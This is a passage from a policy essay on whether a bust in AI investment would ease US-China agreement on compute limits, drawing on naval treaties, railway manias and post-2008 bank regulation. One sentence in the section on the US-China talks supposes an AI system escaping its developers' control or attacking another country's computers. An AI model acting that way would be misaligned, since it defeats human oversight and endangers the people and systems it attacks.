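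If losses weaken the AI industry's allies in Washington, the American win-set (the range of deals that could be ratified at home) grows and an agreement becomes more likely. But Putnam pointed out that a larger win-set also weakens a government's bargaining position. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a stricter cap may get better terms than one who could get any deal ratified. If Chinese negotiators saw American opposition to limits collapse, they would probably ask for more concessions.

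China's leaders have to satisfy people at home even though they don't have to worry about losing a vote. The armed forces want better AI, and many provinces have subsidised data centres they are struggling to fill. Putnam distinguished governments that choose to break an agreement from those that break it because they cannot get their own side to comply. Foreign inspectors might have trouble telling the two apart.

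Win-sets also depend on what happens if the talks fail, because people who would lose little without an agreement will accept fewer agreements. This weakens the argument that a bust makes limits easier to agree. In a bust, governments would give up less by accepting a cap, but they would also have less to fear from going without one, because an AI race that is short of money is slower. They might decide that the fall in investment had made a cap unnecessary.

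### Equal and unequal busts

It matters a lot whether a bust hits both countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Suppose a treaty would fix this ratio, as the naval treaties did for warships, and both governments expect it to stay at 5 without one. To avoid the dangers and expense of a race, each would accept a ratio one point less favorable to itself. The United States would accept 4 or more and China 6 or less, so they could agree on any ratio from 4 to 6.

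A bust that slows both countries equally leaves the expected ratio at 5. Neither side gains by waiting, so both would still accept a freeze at the current ratio. But they may feel less urgency to agree. If each would now give up only half a point, the range of ratios both would accept shrinks to between 4.5 and 5.5.

Suppose the bust hits only the United States. The American chips still exist, so the ratio is 5 on the day of the crash, but both governments expect it to fall to 2 as China keeps building. American officials would gladly freeze the ratio at 5, but China would refuse because it would do much better by waiting. If the bust hit only China, China would want the freeze and the United States would refuse.

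| Situation | Ratio the US expects without a treaty | Ratio China expects | US accepts | China accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust, or an equal one | 5 | 5 | 4 or more | 6 or less | 4 to 6 |
| American bust that both think will last | 2 | 2 | 1 or more | 3 or less | 1 to 3 |
| American bust that the US thinks is temporary | 5 | 2 | 4 or more | 3 or less | none |
| Chinese bust that both think will last | 10 | 10 | 9 or more | 11 or less | 9 to 11 |

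(Each side gives up one point in every row.)

The two governments could still reach a deal after an unequal bust if they expect the same future. In the second row they do, so they could agree on a ratio of 2. A deal is at risk in the third row, where American officials believe their industry will soon recover and Chinese officials believe it won't, so each side sees the other's offer as absurd. An equal bust carries less of this risk, because a mistaken forecast that applies to both countries doesn't change the ratio.

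In the second row, the American president would also face opposition at home. Suppose the Senate would reject any ratio below 4. The president might privately think 2 a good deal, but senators would see a treaty, signed at a moment of weakness, that gave away most of the American lead. In the fourth row, Chinese leaders would have to accept a gap twice as wide as the present one.

Most proposals for AI limits would hold countries to the same limit rather than set a ratio between them. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would apply equally to the United States and China, so the country that is ahead would give up more. China should find such a cap attractive while it is behind, but less so if an American bust convinced its leaders that they were about to overtake the United States.

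### Whether an American bust would help China

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a comment published in December 2025 by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China could benefit from a bust in the long term. Chatham House expects American developers that run short of money to raise their prices, lay off staff and seek more military contracts, since defence spending is more reliable than consumer subscriptions. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025.

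China's AI companies get money from a wider range of sources than American ones, including state investment and subsidies, and have concentrated on smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. If American companies cut back to serving only wealthy customers and governments, Chinese companies could take over the markets they left, particularly in developing countries. China has done something similar with mobile phones, solar power and electric vehicles. Customers who built Chinese models into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch back.

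Chatham House expects a slump to make international governance of AI harder. The American approach would focus on military uses and security, while China's would focus on spreading civilian AI. The US government might also respond to a bust at home with new controls on chip exports, to stop China from catching up.

The results of 2026 have disproved the argument's premise that language models were reaching a plateau. But the rest of the argument does not depend on a plateau, because a financing bust could hurt American developers just as badly.

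A turn to military work would make governments more reluctant to admit inspectors, just as with a public cloud in nuclear-weapons laboratories.

The shift towards cheap Chinese models could have the opposite effect. If China earned its money from small models, it would lose little from a cap on the largest training runs, provided the cap was loose enough to allow those models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 and famous for its low cost, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

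### China's own exposure

China is less insulated from a slump than this argument implies. President Xi Jinping worried publicly about overinvestment in July 2025, asking officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. That November, the national planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, which more than 150 Chinese companies were making.

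Private money also pays for much of China's AI. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The four American companies in Fitzgerald's count spent about four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 while still losing money, so they depend on investors' patience, like their American competitors. Other Chinese companies would suffer directly from an American bust. Zhongji Innolight, for instance, makes optical parts that connect chips in data centres and gets most of its revenue from abroad.

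The Chinese state could make up some of the losses. In March 2025 it announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, meant to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. That is roughly $7 billion a year, or 1% of what the four American companies expected to spend in 2026. Other state funds and local subsidies add to this, but replacing a private boom on the American scale would be much harder. State funding seems more likely to help Chinese AI companies survive a bust than to let them race ahead during it.

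Research by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology, also gives a reason to doubt that China would exploit an American bust quickly. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), Ding argued that observers overrate China because they look at its inventions and overlook how slowly new technology spreads through its economy. On the international indicators he used, China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. Chatham House's argument relies on China being good at practical, widespread adoption. Chinese companies have managed this with electric vehicles, so Ding's averages may be a poor guide to any single technology, but they make China's victory after an American bust look much less certain.

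A completely one-sided bust is therefore hard to imagine. More likely, both countries would suffer, but the United States would suffer more because its companies have invested and borrowed far more. The two governments could then easily disagree about which would recover first.

### Export controls as an obstacle and a bargaining chip

American export controls slow China's progress by denying it the best chips. In the example, an American bust that both sides expected to last reduced the expected ratio from 5 to 2. If export controls kept the expected ratio from falling below 3, China would accept any ratio up to 4, just enough to satisfy the imaginary Senate. So effective controls could make China more willing to agree to a limit, because it would gain less by waiting.

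Chinese leaders may also see each new control as evidence that the United States wants to hold China back and that talk of safety is an excuse. Controls encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually make the controls less effective. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, as they tried to develop their own. He thought the companies were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

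The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits, for example by selling better chips to Chinese data centres that accepted inspections. Putnam noted that linking two issues like this can make a deal possible when neither issue would produce one alone. A bust would give American chipmakers a strong reason to support the offer, since they would have lost many customers at home. But it would also make members of Congress more afraid of China catching up. The small number of orders for H200s suggests that Beijing might want much better chips than it can already buy.

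American policy was moving in the other direction in November 2026. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips and overseas rentals on the 16th, three days before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

### Warships before and after the crash of 1929

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also limited the size of individual cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, but not how many a country could have, so the three navies began competing to build cruisers.

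Britain and the United States tried and failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in the summer of 1927, when the American economy was booming. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted a lower limit on total tonnage, which it could use for fewer, larger ships with heavier guns.

American shipbuilders had paid William Shearer, a publicist who wanted a bigger navy, to help the talks fail. He went to Geneva for three companies (Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News and an affiliate of American Brown Boveri) and fed reporters material hostile to an agreement. The arrangement became public in August 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for more than $250,000 on top of the $51,230 he admitted to receiving. President Herbert Hoover denounced the companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

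Historians generally think Shearer contributed little to the failure at Geneva, because the British and American positions were so far apart. But the affair shows why companies with idle capacity may care about a treaty. American yards had built few large warships since 1922 and wanted orders.

Less than three years later, and six months after the Wall Street crash, the same three countries signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April 1930. It limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended a ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. Without the extension, they could have started building expensive replacements for their old battleships in 1931. The US Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9 that July.

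The naval talks that failed during the boom of 1927 and succeeded during the slump of 1930 are much weaker evidence than they appear that a crash makes limits easier to agree, because Britain and the United States had begun settling their differences before the crash. Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June 1929 and wanted an understanding with the United States. In July, he and President Hoover each suspended work on some planned cruisers, and Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. MacDonald visited Hoover in early October, and on 7 October, more than two weeks before the crash, Britain invited the other naval powers to London. Raymond O'Connor, in *Perilous Equilibrium* (1962), accordingly treats the treaty as above all a political settlement between the two governments.

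Hoover and MacDonald both wanted to save money well before the crash, so budget pressure helped. The Depression probably made the resulting agreement easier to get approved, because fewer people wanted to pay for battleships, but it did not start the negotiations.

Japan's government favored the treaty because it was cutting its budget. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had just returned the yen to the gold standard, which required tight control of spending. The naval staff wanted 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, and the treaty allowed Japan only about 60%. Hamaguchi overrode them and got the treaty ratified in October 1930. The following month a nationalist shot him, and he died of his wounds in August 1931. In Putnam's terms, Hamaguchi had won approval at home, but the coalition that gave it did not last. A new government left the gold standard in December 1931 and began increasing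 spending to end the slump. By 1934 Japan's military budget was roughly twice what it had been in 1931.

### Warships as a jobs programme

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. On 16 June he signed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which provided $3.3 billion for public works. The same day he set aside $238 million of it, about 7%, for 32 warships, including the aircraft carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. The law specifically allowed the president to spend the money on warships within the limits of the London treaty.

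Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the navy, already wanted a stronger fleet, and Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931. Unemployment gave him another reason to build warships and made the money far easier to get, because shipyards could hire quickly and bought steel and machinery from factories all over the country.

The Vinson–Trammell Act, which Roosevelt signed on 27 March 1934, authorised about 102 more ships, enough to bring the navy up to the treaty limits. Congress still had to vote the money for them each year.

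In 1933 the American navy had only about two-thirds of the tonnage that naval treaties allowed, so the limits had barely constrained it. Once Congress wanted more ships, it used the treaty limit as its target, so the buildup didn't break the treaties. Governments that wanted to create jobs might similarly treat an AI cap as a target if it had been set well above what companies could afford during a bust.

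On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty, which ended on 31 December 1936 along with the London limits. Japan walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed there in March limited the size of ships and guns but no longer limited how many ships each country could have.

Historians of the Japanese navy mostly trace Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties to the navy's own leadership rather than to Roosevelt's shipbuilding. Sadao Asada, in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), attributes the decision to a struggle among Japanese officers, in which those who opposed the treaties forced most of those who supported them out of the navy's leadership. Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), also puts much of the responsibility on Japanese naval leaders, who wanted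 equality with the United States. The American programme gave these officers a useful argument and may have hastened a decision they were already working towards.

The most important difference between warships and AI data centres is that governments paid for warships, while private companies pay for most data centres. A naval treaty therefore saved money for the governments that signed it. In a bust, companies would stop building data centres without a treaty, so signing one would save governments almost nothing. If governments took over the funding, they might welcome an agreement that let both countries stop building, as Hoover and MacDonald did. Or they might keep building to protect jobs, as Roosevelt did, though the jobs argument is weaker for data centres than it was for warships, except during construction, because a finished data centre employs few people.

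### Where the US–China talks stood in early December 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

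The American name for this, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because it refers to AI in general. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions of the announcement, and China's calls it an AI dialogue.

The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped its developers' control or attacked computers in the other country, since each government might otherwise suspect the other of ordering the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

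The governments planned to settle such details in November. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. The account cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so its list is probably a fair guide to what Beijing wanted. Bessent's agenda overlapped with that list. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

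It is unclear whether the November session took place. The White House had promised it "by November" and China "in November". On 24 November, a Caixin article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as planned for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a result. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a conversation between leaders would not settle details such as how quickly a laboratory must report an accident.

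Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. It would be extremely hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

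BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, although they had not discussed what these would be. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

None of these understandings limits compute, training run size, the number of data centres or model capability. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue with no commitment to slow AI development. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but said it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

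The countries also disagree about where any rules should come from. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders were still far apart on this in November.

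The sell-off cannot have caused the agreement, because the governments announced it on 25 and 26 September, when share prices were still rising towards their record of 6 October. 玉渊谭天 wrote in early October that a policy window had already opened. The window followed a summer of alarming AI incidents and weeks of calls for stricter regulation.

The Shenzhen meeting fell in the worst week for technology shares, but Trump and Xi had agreed in September to meet there, and Bessent had described the planned talks on testing and human control on 10 November, before that week began. Trump's public position softened a little. On 24 September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), and eight weeks later he accepted the idea of minimum guardrails. Falling share prices might have contributed to this change,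 but so might his party's defeat in the midterms or the year's AI incidents, and neither he nor Bessent publicly connected it to the market.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to decide what to do about tariff cuts and a trade truce that would expire in January.

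## How long a window lasts after a crash

Even if Trump and Xi decided they wanted limits on AI, their officials would need time to write them. Meanwhile, voters would lose interest or blame someone else, and AI companies would recover and start lobbying again. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the US Congress took 22 months to pass its main financial reform, and international regulators took 27 months to publish a new standard for banks. That was fairly quick, but the law and the standard both left many of the hardest details to be settled later, when banks were healthy enough to fight over them.

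An AI treaty would probably take longer than either. The bank regulators already had a committee and an earlier agreement to revise, and AI negotiators have only rough equivalents.

### Three clocks

Supporters of limits need to finish drafting and ratifying an agreement before the public's anger fades and before the industry regains its influence.

Anger about a crash can last for years, and it can close a window as well as open one. The Occupy Wall Street protests began in September 2011, three years after Lehman failed. By then it was too late to get much from Congress, because voters unhappy with the economy had given Republicans control of the House in November 2010.

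Share prices are a poor guide to how fast an industry regains political influence. The Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its March 2000 peak, as Ramzanali points out, but the crypto industry got a law it wanted less than three years after FTX failed. American banks were making record profits by 2013, while regulators were still writing many of the rules Congress had ordered in 2010.

Treaties vary even more in how long they take. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took about 21 months from the opening of formal talks in 2009 to its entry into force, and its negotiators could borrow heavily from a 1991 treaty. Negotiators spent more than two and a half years on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force.

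If a lasting AI bust began in late November 2026, a law that took as long as the 2010 reform would pass in September 2028, weeks before a presidential election. An agreement that took as long as the new bank standard would be ready in February 2029, when a different president would have to decide what to do with it.

But the window can open years after the crash. Congress passed the first major financial laws of the Great Depression in 1933, more than three and a half years after Wall Street crashed, when the economy was near its worst and Roosevelt had just taken office. After the dot-com crash of 2000, Congress did little for two years. It then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules for companies, five weeks after WorldCom admitted a huge fraud. An AI bust might lead to no limits at first and then to a hurried law after a scandal or an accident.

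### Britain's railway mania

The British railway mania of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy than the AI boom. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment in 1847 at 7.3% of British GDP, more than twice what the country spent on its military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, some of it abroad.

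Private investors provided almost all the money, but a railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell it land, which gave Parliament an unusually direct way to limit construction.

| Year | Miles of railway Parliament authorised | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
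| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

(Figures from Odlyzko. The shares of GDP follow from his estimates of investment and GDP.)

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). The new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had promised. Parliament had restricted how much the companies could borrow, so few went bankrupt and shareholders bore most of the losses. Odlyzko told Transformer that the crash did not do too much harm to the wider economy because it left the major banks untouched.

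Investment in British railways peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. This weakens the argument that a crash makes limits cheap. A limit on railway building would still have been expensive then, even though shareholders had been losing money for two years. If AI companies' long contracts have the same effect, public anger could peak well before a cap on data centres stops costing the companies much.

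Parliament created a railway regulator, the Commissioners of Railways, in August 1846, but then lost interest. When one of the salaried commissioners resigned in 1848, the government left the post vacant, according to British History Online's *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870*. By 1850 a parliamentary committee had recommended abolishing the commission. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that Colonel Charles Sibthorp objected to the commission's continuance in August 1850, when MPs were considering its £7,946 of funding. Sibthorp considered it his duty to oppose every railway, but he apparently did not want to pay for a regulator. Parliament abolished the commission in August 1851 and returned its powers to the Board of Trade, a government ministry.

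### Railway directors in Parliament

The industry's influence is clearest in the fight over railway accounts. In 1848 Lord Monteagle, a former chancellor of the exchequer, introduced a bill that would have let dissatisfied shareholders call in government auditors. The House of Lords passed it unanimously. Henry Labouchere, the minister responsible for railways, supported it in the House of Commons, but the Commons rejected it "by a considerable majority", as he recalled in Hansard the following April.

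By then investors had learned that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. The Lords passed a second audit bill in 1849. But in February 1850, according to Hansard, Labouchere told the Commons that MPs who were also railway directors had objected to the government's involvement and offered to draw up their own plan. They then failed to agree on one. Parliament did not require railways to publish accounts in a standard form until 1868, after another crash.

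In 1846, 157 MPs, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons, were on a list of people who had each subscribed at least £2,000 to a new railway. Parliament tried to prevent conflicts of interest by barring MPs from committees considering lines in which they or their constituents had a stake. In *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021) tested whether MPs got around this rule by voting for each other's railways. They identified the MPs who could have traded favours and compared how their projects did. They found that vote trading accounted for nearly a quarter of the railway bills Parliament approved, and that the companies that benefited were later worth less than others.

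That study measures influence during the boom. The defeat of the audit bill in 1848 shows that much of that influence survived a long fall in share prices. The number of railway directors in Parliament also stayed high for decades. The historian Geoffrey Alderman counted between 106 and 132 among MPs from 1868 to 1879. AI executives do not sit in Congress in such numbers, so they would have to rely on lobbying and donations.

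Britain had another railway mania in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the first. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, argues that looser regulation and accounting that was still opaque made it possible.

### American railways after 1873

The American railway crash of 1873 spread to the wider economy. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed on 18 September after struggling to sell bonds for a railway to the Pacific. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, about a quarter of the country's railways went bankrupt, and the economy kept shrinking until 1879.

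Iowa, Wisconsin and Minnesota passed strict railway laws in 1874, soon after the panic, but the campaign behind them began before it. Farmers in a movement called the Grange complained that railways charged too much to carry grain, and Illinois had begun regulating rates in 1871.

Most of these laws did not last. Minnesota weakened its law in 1875, Wisconsin repealed the main parts of its law in 1876, and Iowa repealed its law in 1878. Railway companies had stopped building in these states and blamed the new rules, although they had also stopped building in much of the rest of the country. Towns that wanted a railway during a depression found the argument persuasive. AI companies could make the same argument about data centres after a bust, especially to places with high unemployment.

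Congress was much slower. In 1874 the House voted 121 to 116 for a bill to regulate railway rates, but the Senate did not pass it. The two chambers still could not agree in 1885. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed state lines, which left most long-distance traffic without a regulator. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887, more than 13 years after the panic.

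The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railway rates to be reasonable, banned secret discounts for favoured customers and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. It seems to have come mainly from grievances about rates and monopoly. Congress passed it during a boom, in a year when American companies laid nearly 13,000 miles of track, a record at the time.

The crash probably contributed indirectly to federal railway regulation. Railways with too much track and debt fought price wars on routes where they competed, then charged high rates to towns with only one line. They formed cartels to end the price wars, but the cartels kept collapsing. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway executives wanted federal regulation because it could hold prices up when cartels could not. Other historians give more weight to the farmers and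 merchants who paid the rates.

If AI follows this pattern, the most important political effects of a bust could come ten years after it. A few companies might buy up most of the compute and charge whatever they liked, and Congress might eventually respond. But the Interstate Commerce Act regulated railway prices and did not limit construction. A similar law on compute prices would not stop a company from training a dangerous model, and might even make the training cheaper.

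The act also lost much of its force within ten years. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not grant it that power until 1906.

### What happened to the Dodd-Frank Act

The law that followed the 2008 crisis came faster and was broader. The Obama administration published its proposals in June 2009, and Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. Among other things, the act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gave regulators a way to shut down large failing institutions, and restricted banks' trading for their own profit (the Volcker rule).

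The financial industry could not stop the law, so it lobbied to change its details. Car dealers got an exemption from the new consumer bureau. The Volcker rule originally barred banks from investing in hedge funds, but to win the vote of Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican, Senate negotiators let banks invest up to 3% of their core capital.

Congress also left much of the law for regulators to write. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the act required, and regulators had finished roughly 70% of them after six years. Each rule gave banks another chance to lobby, with fewer journalists and voters watching.

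Banks soon won changes to the act itself. One section required them to move some of their riskier derivatives trading into separate companies without government-insured deposits. In 2013 *The New York Times* found that more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to undo most of this requirement reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Congress passed similar language in December 2014 as part of a spending bill needed to keep the government open.

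In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed less than five years later. In 2025 the Trump administration began dismantling the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

A compute cap would be just as vulnerable if it left the details to regulators. They would have to define a training run, decide how to count the computation used to improve a model after its initial training, and specify which chips an owner must register. AI companies know far more about these questions than most officials. A treaty that set a cap but left the definitions until later could lose much of its effect without any government withdrawing.

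Some crisis laws last much longer. The Glass–Steagall rules of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking, and Congress did not repeal their core until 1999. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform tends to survive if it changes what companies and voters want, for example by encouraging businesses to make investments that depend on it. Investment banks that had grown without competition from ordinary banks had good reason to defend Glass–Steagall for decades. A cap on AI training could gain similar defenders among companies that made chip-monitoring equipment or earned their money from smaller models. But the cap would most need that support in its first years, when it would have few such defenders.

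### Basel III

The 2008 crisis also led to an international standard, which makes it the most encouraging precedent for AI limits. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from the main financial centres, published Basel III on 16 December 2010. The standard raised the basic requirement for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, from 2% to 7% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The 7% includes a new safety buffer. Risk weighting makes safe government bonds count for less than business loans.

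Banks fought this too. In June 2010 their main international lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, warned that the reforms could reduce output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3% over five years. The following month the committee let banks count some kinds of capital that its first draft had excluded. It also gave them until January 2019 to comply in full, more than ten years after Lehman failed. In 2013 it loosened and delayed a new rule on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold.

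The committee finished the last part of Basel III, which limits banks' use of their own models to judge risk, only in December 2017. In July 2023 American regulators published a plan to apply it, which they expected to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks ran advertisements against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to cut the increase to 9%, but regulators did not adopt that version either. At the start of 2026 the United States still had no final rule, eight years after helping to write the standard. A separate American rule that took effect in April 2026 loosened a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow.

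Basel III made banks safer despite its delays and concessions. Large banks held far more capital in 2019 than in 2007. A similar delay would do more harm to an AI agreement. The best models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in 2026, so the danger the agreement was meant to prevent could easily arrive before an eight-year phase-in ended.

### Whether AI has anything like the Basel Committee

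Basel III was agreed quickly partly because the Basel Committee already existed. Central bankers had set it up in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members knew each other and met regularly. They also didn't need parliaments to ratify what they agreed, because Basel standards are not binding. An international limit on AI would be binding, so it would need ratification.

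AI has no committee of this kind. Several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but China is not a member, and the network works on how to test models rather than on limiting them. The new dialogue between the American and Chinese governments had produced no limits by early December 2026. The Basel Committee admitted China in March 2009, six months after Lehman failed, which gives some hope that a crisis can persuade a small group to admit a country it needs.

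The committee also had a text to revise. Basel II, from 2004, already defined bank capital and described how to measure risk, so negotiators could focus on percentages. AI negotiators could borrow some definitions from existing laws. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. These thresholds don't ban anything, but they provide a unit that lawyers and companies already use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes much further, but no government has adopted it as a starting point.

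Shared losses also helped. Banks failed or needed rescuing in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and several other countries, so few governments could say that their own rules had worked. Losses from an AI bust would probably be less evenly shared. American investors and lenders would lose the most, and Chinese officials might conclude that the bust was an American problem.

An earlier agreement on bank capital suggests another route to an international standard. After Mexico and other developing countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital. The banks complained that this would help their Japanese competitors, which held less capital. The United States and Britain then agreed on a joint standard in January 1987, and other countries feared that their banks would lose access to New York and London unless they accepted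 a similar one. The Basel Committee adopted its first capital standard in July 1988, about six years after the crisis.

A country that had limited its own AI companies could likewise press others to accept the same limits, and those companies would have a reason to help. The United States has some leverage through its control of advanced chips. But Chinese AI companies need American customers less than Japanese banks needed access to the New York market. A country that limited its own companies first would also risk falling behind for several years.

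### What studies of many crises find

These cases could be unusual, so larger samples are useful. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's property crash after 2008. Governments usually loosened financial regulation during the boom and tightened it after the crash. The governing party almost always lost power, and its successor had often campaigned against the banks. But the new rules did not always survive the next boom. In 1825, at the height of a boom and after heavy lobbying, Parliament repealed the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted forming companies.

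Dagher chose the crises because they were spectacular, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary crash leads to new rules. The British railway mania is not in the sample and fits the pattern poorly, because Parliament rejected the audit bill and abolished the regulator. Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s is an exception within the sample, because supervision there had not weakened during the boom and the response was milder.

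Another of Dagher's results may matter more for AI. World Bank surveys of banking rules from 2001 to 2011 showed that countries tightened regulation more when a banking crisis had cost their governments more. A bust confined to AI companies and their investors might cost the government little, which suggests a weak regulatory response. An economy-wide crash would lead to a stronger response, but much of it would probably concern lending rather than AI.

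Regulation can also weaken without any change in the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's budget stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom, then rose sharply after the crash. An AI inspectorate could likewise have plenty of money just after a bust, when few companies would be trying to exceed a cap. It could then have too little when more companies were trying to.

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (2014), by Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi, uses data on around 70 countries from 1975 to 2010 to study the political effects of financial crises. After a crisis, voters moved away from the political centre, governing coalitions became weaker and oppositions became more divided. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi concluded that the resulting deadlock made major economic reforms less likely.

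*Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. The paper found no similar rise after ordinary recessions. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years.

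This deadlock seems to contradict Dagher's finding that governments overhaul regulation after a crash. Timing may explain part of the difference. A newly elected government can pass a large law while it still has a majority, as the Democrats did in 2010, before later elections divide the legislature. The studies also cover different reforms, and voters may agree on punishing banks but disagree about who should pay for debt relief.

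Deadlock would especially hurt a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Far-right parties also tend to distrust international agreements, though a party that disliked both technology companies and foreign treaties might support strict limits at home. Both studies of voting cover financial crises, mainly banking crises, so they offer little evidence about a bust in which banks don't fail. Such a bust would probably hurt a treaty's chances in the Senate less than a banking crisis would, but it would also lead fewer people to demand new rules.

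### Drafting before the crash

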